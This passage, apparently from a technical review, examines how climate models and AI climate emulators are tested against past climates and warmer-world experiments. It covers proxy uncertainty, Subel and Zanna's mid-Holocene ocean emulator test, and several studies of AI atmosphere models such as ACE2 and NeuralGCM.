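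For example, suppose a region cooled by 3 °C, the proxies record this correctly, and a model predicts 2 °C. A reconstruction that gives the proxies and the model equal weight shows 2.5 °C of cooling. Compared with the reconstruction, the model appears to produce 80% of the cooling, when it actually produces 67%.

A reconstruction of sea temperatures combined proxies with simulations from one model, CESM1.2, which was among the coldest of the newer PMIP models. The result was colder than estimates from the proxies alone, and Kageyama and colleagues think the choice of model may be the reason. If so, testing models against the reconstruction would favour CESM1.2 and any other model that cools too much. To avoid depending on it, they also compared the simulations with proxy data that hadn't been combined with climate model simulations.

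Tests of AI atmosphere models have a similar problem when the models are trained on ERA5 and scored against other years of ERA5. The test years may be new to the AI model, but any lasting error in ERA5's underlying forecasting model will appear in both the training data and the reference. An AI model that learned the error would score better for reproducing it.

### The argument from past to future

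Researchers test models on past climates mainly because they want to know whether to trust predictions of the future. The argument has four premises:

1. The reconstruction correctly shows how the past climate differed from today's.
2. The simulation included the causes that produced the difference.
3. The model got the response right because it represents the responsible processes correctly.
4. The same processes will determine how the climate responds in the future.

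If all four premises are true, a model that got some feature of a past climate right can be trusted to predict that feature in the future. Each of them is open to objections.

Proxies can often show the direction of a change but not its size. For example, plants respond to carbon dioxide as well as to climate. The low carbon dioxide level of the Last Glacial Maximum changed vegetation about as much as temperature and rainfall did, so pollen can make the period look drier than it was. In the reconstructions Kageyama and colleagues list, estimates of tropical ocean cooling range from 1.2 to 2.5 °C. If a model simulated 2 °C of cooling, its cooling would be 67% too strong by the lowest estimate and 20% too weak by the highest.

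This uncertainty has changed which models appear inaccurate. Certain simulations seemed to cool the tropical oceans too much when compared with the older sea-temperature data. That apparent error disappears with the newer proxy data, but other simulations now seem to cool the oceans too little.

The causes of past climate changes are also uncertain. Researchers know the Earth's past orbit and the composition of its air well, but reconstructions of the ice sheets differ in height by several hundred metres in some places. Schmidt and colleagues warn that researchers may blame a model for an error that comes from a wrong assumption about these causes. Hargreaves and colleagues give a possible example. In the proxy data, the land cooled 3.3 times as much as the sea, compared with 1.9 to 3.1 times in the models. The simulations may have been missing the effect of dust in the air, which could have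 cooled the land more than the sea.

Even when the proxies and causes are accurate, a model can get the right answer through the wrong process. Braconnot and colleagues state that when many models reproduce an observed pattern, PMIP takes this as a sign that their mechanisms are realistic. But suppose a model strengthens the African monsoon too much in response to ocean warming and too little in response to spreading vegetation. The two errors could cancel in the mid-Holocene, when vegetation spread across the Sahara, and the model would then make the monsoon too strong in a future where the ocean warms but the vegetation hardly changes. Brierley and colleagues therefore recommend checking both a regional result and the processes behind it.

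The premise that the same processes will matter in the future is the hardest to defend in general. The mid-Holocene mostly redistributed sunlight between seasons and latitudes, and the Last Glacial Maximum was cold and had huge ice sheets. Future warming comes mainly from greenhouse gases. Braconnot and colleagues acknowledge that how strongly the climate responds depends on its state and on what is changing it, mainly because clouds react differently.

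Researchers can test this premise by running the same models for both periods. If the models with the strongest response in the past also have the strongest response in the future, the past test provides evidence about the future. A 2012 study tentatively found such a link between models' cooling at the Last Glacial Maximum and their climate sensitivity. The Harrison review repeated the analysis with newer models and found no detectable correlation. Annan noted doubts about one or two of the models, but warned against going too far in excluding them afterwards, because it's easy to cherry-pick from such a small group. Excluding models afterwards would also mean selecting them based on test results.

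Other features have fared better. Schmidt and colleagues found that some measures of how well models simulated past climates were related to the models' projections of rainfall, temperature or sea ice, although other comparisons depended too much on uncertain causes or on relationships that changed over time. The argument is also stronger for broad contrasts. Temperature changes more over land than over sea, and more at high latitudes than in the tropics, in both cold and warm past climates and in projections.

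The evidence therefore supports trusting particular features of a model, not the whole model. Similarly, Harrison said in the University of Reading's news item that she considered the general course of simulated global warming reliable enough to estimate what it would take to limit that warming, but she urged considerable caution about using the projections for local planning.

### Testing against nature or against a parent simulation

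When an AI emulator imitates a simulation, the argument also assumes that the emulator responds to new conditions as its parent simulation does. Researchers can test this premise much more thoroughly than the others, because they can run the parent simulation under any conditions they choose and get a complete map without proxy errors. For the real world, they have only a few past climates to test against.

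But a test against the parent measures only half of the path from the emulator to reality. The amplitude ratios of the two halves multiply:

emulator / reality = (emulator / parent) × (parent / reality)

This is exact if all the ratios use the same places and weights, because the parent's standard deviation cancels. The same rule applies to the average response. The table below shows invented cases.

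| Emulator / parent | Parent / reality | Emulator / reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 |

The first row is the earlier case of a faithful emulator whose parent responds too weakly. In the second row, the emulator produces 70% of its parent's response and the parent produces 60% of the real one, so the emulator produces 42% of the real response. If rainfall really increased by 400 mm, the parent would predict an increase of 240 mm and the emulator 168 mm. A user who knew only the result of the test against the parent might correct the emulator's prediction by dividing it by 0.7, but that would raise it to 240 mm, which is still 160 mm too low.

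The third row shows how a test against nature can mislead when it is the only test. The emulator damps its parent's exaggerated response, and the two errors cancel almost exactly, so its amplitude looks nearly perfect. If developers later fixed the damping, the emulator's predictions would become 40% too strong.

Uncertainty about the parent also carries over to the emulator. If the parent produces between 50% and 80% of the real response, an emulator with a ratio of 0.7 produces between 35% and 56% of it. Making the emulator more faithful wouldn't narrow the relative uncertainty, because it comes entirely from the ratio of the parent's response to the real one.

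Mean offsets add instead of multiplying. An emulator that warms 0.3 °C less than its parent, which in turn warms 0.5 °C less than reality, is 0.8 °C too cool. Correlations follow neither rule. If the emulator has a correlation of 0.8 with its parent and the parent has a correlation of 0.7 with reality, the emulator's correlation with reality can be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99. It equals the product, 0.56, only if the emulator's departures from its parent are unrelated to the parent's errors. Pattern agreement with a parent is therefore weak evidence of pattern agreement with reality unless the parent is very accurate.

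Testing an emulator against a climate model that didn't supply its training data is stricter than testing it against the model it was trained on, but it still doesn't show whether the emulator matches the real climate. In the simulations that Bartlein, Harrison and Izumi examined, every model made mid-Holocene summers in central Eurasia warmer and drier. An emulator trained on several of those models and tested on another would predict the same direction of change as the test model, but pollen records contradict that direction.

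## An AI ocean model tested on the climate of 6,000 years ago

Ocean emulators were known to have trouble predicting the magnitude of changes before Subel and Zanna tested theirs on a past climate. *Samudra* (Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI ocean model that stays stable for centuries. In an eight-year test, the model's average temperatures by latitude and depth had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the simulation it imitates. But at most depths it underestimated the slow temperature trends over those eight years by 20 to 50%, and in longer runs it responded only weakly to climate-change forcing.

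Subel and Zanna deliberately chose a mild test of how well such emulators predict a response, and scored the predictions against the parent simulation.

### Two emulators and two climates

The parent model is CESM2, a climate model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. *A Comparison of the CMIP6 midHolocene and lig127k Simulations in CESM2* (Otto‐Bliesner, Brady and colleagues, 2020) describes its simulation of the mid-Holocene, which ran for 700 years after 323 years to let the modeled climate settle. The simulation used Earth's orbit from 6,000 years ago, when the planet came closest to the Sun near the September equinox, rather than near the December solstice as it does today. It also lowered carbon dioxide from about 285 to 264 parts per million and removed farmland and cities. The northern continents became more than 2 °C warmer in summer.

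The ocean of 6,000 years ago differs from the pre-industrial ocean mainly in its seasons. In the tropical Pacific, monthly temperatures shift by about as much as they normally vary over a year. Yet almost all temperatures and salinities stay within the pre-industrial range, so if an emulator trained on the pre-industrial ocean fails here, unfamiliar values are unlikely to be the reason.

Subel and Zanna trained one emulator on 3,500 months of the pre-industrial simulation (the control emulator) and another on the mid-Holocene simulation (the Holocene emulator). Both predict temperature and salinity one month at a time. Their inputs are the current state of the ocean, the heat entering its surface, the force of the wind in two directions and the incoming sunlight. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next month.

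To measure the change in average temperature, Subel and Zanna ran the control emulator for 100 years in its own climate and took five starting states from the last 40 years. From each state, they ran it for 150 years under each climate's forcing and calculated the response from the final 25 years. Starting from the emulator's own states rather than CESM2's keeps the emulator's usual errors out of the response.

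They did the reverse with the Holocene emulator and flipped the sign of the result, which assumes that the change from one climate to the other is equal and opposite to the change back. Finally, they averaged the response along each line of latitude in each ocean basin to get a cross-section of latitude against depth, and compared its top 1,000 m with the difference between the two CESM2 simulations.

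### Two baselines without memory

The emulators receive their heat and wind from the CESM2 simulation of the new climate. The heat flux depends partly on the simulated sea surface temperature, so the inputs already contain some information about the temperatures the emulators have to predict. Subel and Zanna built two baselines to measure how much.

The local linear baseline is a regression, fitted separately at each location and depth:

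temperature change = β₁ × change in heat flux + β₂ × change in east–west wind force + β₃ × change in north–south wind force

For seasonal changes, it has a fourth term for sunlight. It uses only the forcing directly above each point and has no information about the ocean's earlier state.

The forcing-only network has the same architecture as the emulator and receives the forcing over the whole globe, but like the local linear baseline, it doesn't receive the ocean's state. A feature that the linear baseline reproduces is probably a direct local effect of the forcing. If the forcing-only network reproduces a feature that the linear baseline misses, that feature depends on forcing elsewhere, or on forcing in a non-linear way, but doesn't require memory. Subel and Zanna conclude that a feature neither baseline can reproduce requires the evolving state of the ocean. This inference is a little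 less secure than the others, because a baseline can also fail if it learned badly.

The baselines also do well on an index of El Niño strength, so a high score on it is weak evidence that an emulator has learned ocean dynamics. The emulators' index has a correlation above 0.98 with CESM2's in both climates, but the local linear baseline reaches 0.90, and the forcing-only network reproduces the index too. The network also nearly matches the control emulator in predicting how El Niño's structure below the surface differs between the climates, with a correlation of 0.88 against 0.89.

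The baselines do much worse on changes in variability. In the mid-Holocene simulation, temperatures in the top 200 m fluctuate more in some places and less in others. The control emulator's map of these changes has a correlation of 0.73 with the reference, compared with 0.15 for the local linear baseline and 0.29 for the forcing-only network. The emulator must therefore have learned something about the ocean that isn't available from the forcing alone.

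### Pattern and amplitude in each ocean

Every row of the table shows results for the control emulator except the second, where each emulator simulated only the climate it was trained on. The last column is the correlation divided by the amplitude ratio, a calculation that is not from the paper. Multiplying the predicted differences by this value minimizes their squared error.

| Response | Pattern correlation | Amplitude ratio | Best multiplier |
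|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal range, Pacific | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| Seasonal range, Pacific, each emulator in its own climate | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| Annual mean, Pacific | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| Annual mean, tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Annual mean, Atlantic, top 150 m | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| Annual mean, Southern Ocean | 0.59 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Annual mean, Indian Ocean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

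The seasonal range here is the temperature difference between September–November and March–May in the top 500 m of the ocean. It was the control emulator's best result, with a correlation of 0.87. The baselines reached only 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator's prediction could not have been a direct copy of the forcing pattern. The new sunlight input was important, because the correlation fell to 0.52 when Subel and Zanna left it at its pre-industrial values.

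The amplitude was about a third too low. The architecture isn't the cause, since emulators trained on both climates can reproduce the difference at full amplitude (second row). The amplitude is too low only when an emulator predicts a climate it wasn't trained on. The Holocene emulator had almost the same problem when predicting the other climate, with a correlation of 0.89 and an amplitude ratio of 0.72.

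The annual mean was harder to predict. The control emulator did best in the tropical Pacific, where even the peaks were about right. Its response there ranged from −0.51 to 0.32 °C, compared with −0.43 to 0.38 °C in the reference. Its strongest cooling was 19% too strong, but its response was too weak overall, with an amplitude ratio of 0.73.

Farther north in the Pacific, both emulators show warming where CESM2 has none. From 20° to 65° north, the correlation was 0.24 for the control emulator and −0.27 for the Holocene emulator. In the Indian Ocean, the strongest surface cooling was 0.29 °C instead of 0.69 °C. Over the whole Atlantic, down to 1,000 m, the control emulator's correlation was 0.03.

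Across the Pacific, the two emulators' responses also correlate more strongly with each other (0.76) than with CESM2's (0.44 and 0.43). The emulators were trained on different climates but made many of the same errors, so agreement between them is not a reason to trust either.

### The missing cooling

CESM2's upper ocean is cooler across wide areas in the mid-Holocene, and the emulators largely miss this. Subel and Zanna attribute it to changes that build up slowly in the ocean interior. Running the emulators for longer doesn't help, because their responses settle within about 75 years in every basin. Between 200 and 1,000 m, the control emulator's response map had a correlation of 0.01 with the reference.

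The part of this error that is the same everywhere doesn't affect pattern correlation or amplitude ratio. But the missing cooling is uneven, so some of it does affect the scores. Subel and Zanna suspect that the missing cooling explains the false warming in the North Pacific, where it should have offset local heating. Their root-mean-square errors include the uniform part, but combine it with every other error. A mean offset for each basin would show the uniform part directly, which would help anyone who wants to know how much heat the ocean holds.

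### Similar amplitude ratios, opposite corrections

The best multipliers for the Pacific seasonal range and the Pacific annual mean are 1.3 and 0.7, so the first prediction should be stronger and the second weaker. Their amplitude ratios are nearly the same, at 0.66 and 0.62, so a reader who saw only those ratios might increase both predictions by about half.

The seasonal prediction gets most of the pattern right, but its differences are too small. Multiplying them by 1.3 would lower the centred error from 0.29 to 0.24 of the reference variance. The annual-mean prediction puts so much of its warming and cooling in the wrong places that weakening its differences by 30% would reduce the error, but only from 0.84 to 0.81. The Indian Ocean prediction has the lowest amplitude ratio in the table, but no multiplier would reduce its error.

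These calculations require the correlation and the amplitude ratio to be centred and weighted in the same way. The amplitude ratio is a ratio of area-weighted standard deviations, so it is centred. An ordinary correlation is also centred, but the multipliers are only approximate if it doesn't use the same area weights.

A bigger problem is that the multiplier depends on when training stopped. Subel and Zanna report that, across versions of the control emulator saved before its skill declined, the correlation for the Pacific annual mean ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 and the amplitude ratio from 0.39 to 0.63. The version in the table has the lowest correlation and almost the highest amplitude ratio.

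The best multiplier for another version could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7, depending on how the scores are paired. It is therefore unclear whether emulators of this kind respond too strongly or too weakly in the Pacific, given how well they reproduce the pattern. The seasonal result is somewhat firmer because the Holocene emulator's multiplier, 1.2, is close to the control emulator's.

### The right pattern from a simple regression

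Near 60°S, the local linear baseline produces the same pattern of surface warming as the emulator but less than a third of the right amplitude. The table compares the models in that region and four others. Each cell gives the pattern correlation and then the amplitude ratio.

| Region | Control emulator | Local linear baseline | Forcing-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 60°S, top 200 m | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.48 |
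| 52–35°S | 0.81 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.65 / 0.36 |
| Tropical Pacific | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.77 / 0.40 |
| Whole Pacific | 0.44 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| Indian Ocean | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.38 |

Near 60°S, the correlations for the emulator and the regression on local heat and wind differ only between 0.80 and 0.82, which is far too little to matter on a map with a few broad features. An evaluator who looked only at these correlations would conclude that the emulator had learned nothing beyond the regression. The two models' amplitude ratios, 0.87 and 0.29, differ clearly.

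The baseline's weakness is easy to correct if the reference result is known. By the same arithmetic as before, its best multiplier is 0.82/0.29, or about 2.8. This would cut its centred error from 0.61 to 0.33 of the reference variance, slightly below the emulator's 0.36. The emulator's advantage in this region therefore comes entirely from its more accurate magnitudes.

That advantage is still real, because the factor of 2.8 comes from the mid-Holocene reference. Someone predicting an unknown climate would have to estimate the factor elsewhere, but the baseline's best multiplier varies too much between regions for that. It is 1.9 between 52° and 35° south, 0.9 in the tropical Pacific and 0.2 in the Indian Ocean. The emulator came within 13% of the right amplitude near 60°S without this kind of correction.

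The reason the baseline is so weak there is less certain. It learned from year-to-year fluctuations, which may be too short for the ocean to respond fully, while the mid-Holocene forcing lasts for centuries. This is a more likely explanation than the penalty in its regression, which would shrink the coefficients by only about 9% for unrelated forcings.

In the tropical Pacific, however, the forcing-only network has a better correlation and a lower total error than the emulator, though the network's response is much too weak. If each model's response were scaled by its best multiplier, the centred error would be 0.41 for the network and 0.59 for the emulator. The network also has the better pattern in the Indian Ocean. Subel and Zanna accept that much of the annual-mean pattern can be recovered from the forcing, and they base their case for the emulator mainly on the amplitude and depth of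 its response.

The evidence from depth is persuasive because a multiplier can't change it. Subel and Zanna measured the average depth of the response as

centroid depth = Σ s(z) z Δz / Σ s(z) Δz

where s(z) is the root-mean-square response in the layer at depth z and Δz is the thickness of that layer. Doubling the response doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so the result stays the same. Between 52° and 35° south, the emulator and the local linear baseline have the same correlation, but the baseline's response is 95 m too shallow, while the emulator's is within 1 m of the reference. Across the whole Southern Ocean, the centroid is at 442 m in CESM2, 339 m in the emulator and 259 m in the local linear baseline. The emulator carries the response deeper than either baseline does, though usually not deep enough.

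The magnitude of a response also helps identify its cause. Subel and Zanna changed one forcing at a time and looked again at the warming near 60°S, which reaches 0.16 °C in CESM2. The emulator produced 0.16 °C with all the new forcings, 0.12 °C with only the new heat flux, and less than 0.05 °C with any other forcing changed alone. Some of these smaller responses had a similar correlation with the reference, so the correlations alone would not have identified heat as the main cause.

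The sum of the emulator's responses to the separate forcings had a correlation of about 0.99 with its response to all of them together, in every basin Subel and Zanna examined. Falasca's approach of testing with small pushes relies on this kind of additivity. But additivity doesn't show that the emulator is right. Near the poles, changes in sea ice make the real response non-linear, and the emulator doesn't represent sea ice. Checking whether CESM2's own response is additive would take simulations that change one forcing at a time, and none exist for the mid-Holocene.

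### Response skill during training

Each emulator was trained twice, from different random starting points. In these four runs, test error was a poor guide to response skill, measured as the pattern correlation with the reference. All four runs reached their usual skill within about the first 50 passes through the training data.

In the two runs on the pre-industrial climate, the average correlation then fell sharply, to 0.21 and 0.12 for the Pacific and to about zero in both runs for the Atlantic. The runs on the mid-Holocene climate declined less, and their weakest versions recovered with further training. Differences between the starting states of an emulator's runs did not reliably indicate its skill either, because the relationship changed from one training run to another.

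Some developers already avoid choosing a version by its short-term error. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), on an AI model of the atmosphere, runs each candidate version freely for about five years and reports the one that best reproduces the long-term average climate. This is a sensible improvement for a model that has to run for years. But Subel and Zanna's test error also measured average climate, using 100-year runs, and it didn't identify the versions with the best response, so developers may need to test the response itself.

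Using the mid-Holocene response to choose which version to report makes the test somewhat less independent. Subel and Zanna discovered the collapse by looking at that response, and then reported an early version of the control emulator instead of the one with the lowest training error. They disclose this and say they did not choose the best version for any region. The Pacific correlation of 0.44 supports this claim, since it is the lowest among the early versions of that run. But leaving out the late versions removed the worst results. A developer without a mid-Holocene reference could easily have kept a version with a Pacific correlation of 0.2 or less.

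Differences between training runs also make small improvements hard to interpret. When Subel and Zanna added the flow of fresh water into the ocean as an input, the Pacific correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.65, but the second run of the control emulator reached 0.64 to 0.70 without that input. Replacing the mid-Holocene freshwater values with pre-industrial ones barely changed the result, so the improvement probably had little to do with mid-Holocene rainfall or melting ice. In the Southern Ocean, the emulator with fresh water did worse.

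### How far the result reaches

Because the study used four training runs and one parent model, its most reliable findings are those that appear in both emulators. These include a seasonal pattern that is accurate but too weak, greater skill in the tropical Pacific than farther north, and a failure to reproduce the cooling. Exact values for one region are much less reliable, as Subel and Zanna acknowledge. A different parent model might also be easier or harder to imitate.

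The scores measure agreement with CESM2, not with the ocean of 6,000 years ago. Otto‐Bliesner and colleagues report mismatches between the simulation and evidence from the period. They suggest possible reasons, including processes missing from the model and errors in dating the evidence. They also kept vegetation close to its modern distribution, although vegetation was different at the time.

The emulator also used winds and heat fluxes from CESM2, which had already simulated the mid-Holocene. For a new future scenario, these inputs wouldn't already be available. A user would have to run the slow CESM2 model first, which removes much of the reason for having an emulator, or take the inputs from an AI model of the atmosphere. Any errors in that model's winds and heat fluxes would also affect the predicted ocean response.

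## AI atmosphere models tested on warmer climates and record extremes

The atmosphere has warmed noticeably within the period of satellite observations, so evaluators can train an AI atmosphere model on the earlier part of the record and test it on the later, warmer part. Henn and colleagues did this with their eight models. The training period was meant to be 1979–2014, and the test period was 2015–2024. The training data of one model, DLESyM, ran to mid-2016, which may have given it a small advantage. Each model received the observed sea temperatures.

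### Failures of size, shape and sign

Even in the training years, most models tended to make trends too small, though they got the direction right for most variables, such as temperature and humidity. The models differed more in the test decade. DLESyM, the two ArchesWeather models and NeuralGCM followed the additional warming fairly closely, while ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 warmed too little. NeuralGCM is a hybrid model from Google that calculates large-scale air movements with conventional physics and uses neural networks for the rest.

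The AI models mostly didn't reproduce the spatial pattern of rainfall trends in ERA5, where rain increased in the tropical rain belt of the central Pacific and decreased in the subtropics. But ERA5's rainfall trends differ from those in observational datasets.

The models did much better on El Niño, and most reproduced its effects on temperature and rain slightly more accurately than the physics-based model did. The training years contain several El Niños. They contain no year in which every sea was 2 or 4 °C warmer, which was the last test. The results fall into three groups:

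- NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to what physics-based models predict. The air over the sea warmed about as much as the water, and the land warmed more.
- ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen warmed the world without the extra warming over land, which is a failure of shape.
- ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 warmed the air over the sea too little, a failure of size, and cooled the land, a failure of sign.

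The three models that cooled the land are the same three that warmed too little in 2015–2024. The eight models came from six groups of developers, and if the two failures were unrelated, they would affect the same three groups by chance only one time in 20. This weak evidence suggests that testing models on a warm decade left out of their training can show which ones will fail badly in a much warmer world. Accuracy in the training years is a worse guide, because cBottle-1.3, one of the three, had one of the better maps of warming trends for those years.

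Part of the problem may be the values that developers put in place of sea temperature over land, since a neural network needs a number in every grid cell. For cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 they used a constant that didn't change when the seas warmed, so these models received warmer oceans next to unchanged land. But ArchesWeather also used a constant and didn't cool the land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled it without needing any such values, so Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors must matter too. DLESyM's success is also a little less impressive than it looks, because the warmer land may have been partly built into its input. Its developers filled the land with values interpolated from the sea and warmed those as well.

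Unlike the earlier ACE2, ACE2.1-ERA5 doesn't reproduce the historical warming trend. Henn and colleagues think the likely reason is that the new version no longer receives the carbon dioxide level as an input. That fits the earlier test in which ACE2 warmed too little with carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level.

### Four related tests

Four other studies tested some of these models or closely related ones. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature* (Zhang, 2025) compares three AI models with a physics-based one, with seas warmed by 2 °C. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tests NeuralGCM on storms, El Niño and warmer seas. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compares ACE2's regional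 trends with the historical record. *ACE2-SOM* (Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of ACE2 trained on simulations with several carbon dioxide levels.

| Study | Design | Reference | Pattern result | Magnitude result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henn and colleagues | Eight models; 1979–2024, then seas 2 and 4 °C warmer | ERA5; a physics-based model for the warmer seas | Direction of training-period trends mostly right; land cooled in three models under warmer seas | Most trends too small |
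| Zhang | ACE2, cBottle and NeuralGCM; ten years with seas 2 °C warmer | One physics-based model | More rain in the tropics in all three; extra land warming only in NeuralGCM | Average rain about right; increase in extreme tropical rain 67–98% of the reference |
| Chen and colleagues | NeuralGCM; 36 years with seas 2 and 4 °C warmer | Seven physics-based models | Correlation of 0.62 for warming by latitude and height, excluding the stratosphere | Warming near the surface 92% of the reference at 2 °C and 71% at 4 °C |
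| Rucker and colleagues | ACE2 and NeuralGCM; trends of 1981–2014 | ERA5 | Strong Arctic warming in both; no drying of dry regions in NeuralGCM | Increase in extreme heat too small in the US Southwest |
| Clark and colleagues | ACE2-SOM; trained at 1, 2 and 4 times present carbon dioxide, tested at 3 times and with changing levels | The parent simulation | Maps of temperature and rainfall change accurate at 3 times | Final warming right; air warms too fast after a sudden increase |

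The percentages for Zhang and for Chen and colleagues are the AI model's response divided by the reference response, calculated from the figures in the two studies.

### What serves as the truth in a world nobody has observed

Predictions for uniformly warmer seas can only be checked against other models. Zhang used AM4, a physics-based atmosphere model from the US agency NOAA. Henn and colleagues used GFDL-CM4, whose atmospheric component is also AM4, so any error in AM4's response to the warming would affect both studies.

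Theory helps predict the direction and pattern of the response to warming. A few kilometres up, temperatures over land and sea are fairly even. Moist air over the sea cools less with height as the climate warms, so the air aloft warms more than the sea surface. Dry air over land lacks this effect, so the land surface has to warm more to match the warming aloft.

Theory helps much less with the size of the warming. Comparing several physics-based models at least gives a range. In the seven that Chen and colleagues used, the air near the surface warmed by 1.01 to 1.09 °C for each degree of sea warming. But that range shows only how much the models disagree, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. For example, Rucker and colleagues found that physics-based models exaggerated the warming of the tropical upper air between 1981 and 2014. An AI model that predicts somewhat less warming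 there than AM4 could therefore be the more accurate of the two.

When Zhang tested ACE2 and cBottle with warmer seas, the models' upper tropical air warmed only about as much as the air near the surface. Theory and the historical record both show more warming higher up, so the models have the pattern wrong, whether or not AM4 has the right magnitude.

### Good historical trends, poor response

However, ACE2 and NeuralGCM both reproduced the 1981–2014 warming of the tropical upper air well, and more accurately than the physics-based models did. An evaluator who had only this result would have expected ACE2 to reproduce tropical upper-air warming well in Zhang's experiment too.

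There are at least two reasons why it didn't. First, most of the period wasn't new to the models. NeuralGCM's training data covered all of it, and ACE2's covered everything except 1996–2010. Rucker and colleagues acknowledge that the test is in-distribution but argue that it is still informative, because training only rewarded accurate forecasts over hours or days, which doesn't guarantee realistic trends over decades. That is a fair point, but the test only shows that the short steps add up correctly in a familiar climate. Second, ACE2 received the rising carbon dioxide level in the historical test, while Zhang kept it constant.

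The historical sea temperatures and sea ice also helped. Both models reproduced the rapid warming of the Arctic, for example, and Rucker and colleagues think this is probably because the input already included the retreat of the ice. Over land, far from these inputs, the results were more mixed. Rucker and colleagues looked at the trend in each year's highest temperature. Both models got it about right in Western Europe, but only NeuralGCM did in the US Midwest, and in the US Southwest both made the increase too small. (In the study's detailed results, the physics-based models did capture the Southwest trend, though its list of key points says they didn't.)

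The air over the US Southwest and southern South America has also become drier. Neither NeuralGCM nor the physics-based models showed drying in either region. ACE2 reproduced the drying in South America and some of the drying in the Southwest. Neither AI model represents soil moisture. Rucker and colleagues suggest that this omission may explain the errors in both heat and drying, but testing this would require training a model with land data.

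Rucker and colleagues ran each AI model 37 times from different starting dates and counted a trend as captured, or "about right" in these results, if the ERA5 value lay within the middle 90% of the runs. A model whose runs differ a lot passes this test more easily than one whose runs agree. The test also doesn't distinguish a trend near the middle of the range from one near its edge, so an amplitude ratio would be useful to add.

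### Rainfall that is right on average

Rainfall was the best result in Zhang's experiment. All three AI models increased global rain by about as much as AM4, roughly 3% per degree. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also reproduced the way in which regions where rain exceeds evaporation get wetter and regions where evaporation exceeds rain get drier. (Zhang couldn't check this for cBottle, which doesn't predict evaporation.)

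A simple calculation gives much of that pattern:

change in (rain − evaporation) ≈ 0.07 × warming × present (rain − evaporation)

The factor is 0.07 because air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree of warming, so 2 °C of warming increases the existing contrasts by 14%. Because this baseline can produce the main pattern from the present climate alone, matching that pattern is weak evidence that a model can simulate a warmer climate. But ACE2 and NeuralGCM also expanded the dry subtropical zones towards the poles, as AM4 did, and the baseline can't produce that expansion.

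The AI models may also have got the average rainfall right partly by luck. In the tropics, rain stays light until the air above a place holds water vapour equivalent to a layer of water about 50 mm deep, then increases sharply. In a warmer climate this threshold rises, and rain in the most humid air gets heavier. The models generally raised the threshold too little, which tends to produce too much rain, and strengthened the heaviest rain too little, which tends to produce too little. Zhang thinks these errors offset each other in the average.

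They don't cancel out in the extremes. For the heaviest 0.1% of days in the tropics, rain increased per degree of warming by 4.6% in AM4, 4.5% in cBottle, 3.8% in NeuralGCM and 3.1% in ACE2. Someone designing drains with ACE2 would allow for only about two thirds of the increase that AM4 predicts, even though the two models agree on the average.

### A deficit that grows with the warming

Chen and colleagues tested NeuralGCM at two levels of warming, enough to check whether one multiplier could correct its weak response. In their 36-year runs, near-surface air warmed by 0.97 °C per degree of sea warming when the seas were 2 °C warmer (1.94 °C in total), but by only 0.75 °C per degree when they were 4 °C warmer (3.00 °C in total). The second 2 °C of sea warming therefore added only 1.06 °C.

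With the sea warmed by 4 °C, the physics-based models averaged 1.05 °C of warming per degree of sea warming. If their response is proportional to sea warming, as is roughly true of such models, NeuralGCM's response at 2 °C should be multiplied by about 1.08 to match theirs. The same multiplier at 4 °C would leave its response 23% too weak. In separate one-year runs, NeuralGCM's response fell less sharply, from 96% of the reference at 1 °C to 85% at 4 °C. Chen and colleagues expected some underestimate because NeuralGCM lacks feedbacks from the land surface.

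NeuralGCM warmed too little, but its rainfall increased too much. Rainfall rose by 4.1% per degree of sea warming, about 20% more than the 3.4% in the physics-based models. Correcting the warming and the rainfall increase by the same factor would therefore make one of them worse.

Some parts of the response had the wrong sign. For each degree of warming, the belt of strong westerly winds in the Southern Hemisphere moved 0.38° of latitude towards the pole in the physics-based models, but 0.64° towards the equator in NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM also cooled the tropical stratosphere, the layer above the weather, far too much. The stratosphere has cooled in recent decades while the seas have warmed, but rising carbon dioxide and the loss of ozone caused most of that cooling. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input, so it has probably learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. The pattern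 correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.39 when Chen and colleagues included the stratosphere.

cBottle provides a clear example of a sign that depends on how unfamiliar the condition is. This model, from the chip maker Nvidia, generates each weather map directly from the sea temperatures instead of stepping forward in time. A warmer planet should lose more energy to space. When Zhang warmed all seas by 2 °C, cBottle's planet gained energy instead, which would cause runaway warming if the sea temperatures could respond. When Zhang warmed only patches of the sea, the sign was right. Such patches resemble an El Niño, so the training data contained something similar.

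Zhang credits NeuralGCM's better results to its physical equations for air movement. These equations probably help, but they are not sufficient, because there are still errors in the winds. They are also not always an advantage. In Rucker and colleagues' historical comparison, ACE2, which is entirely data-driven, reproduced the warming outside the tropics better than NeuralGCM.

### Training on more than one climate

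Clark and colleagues used ACE2-SOM to test whether more varied training data solve the problem. The model connects ACE2 to a simplified ocean, a single layer of water that exchanges heat with the air. They trained it on physics-based simulations of climates that had settled at one, two and four times the present carbon dioxide level, then tested it at three times the present level.

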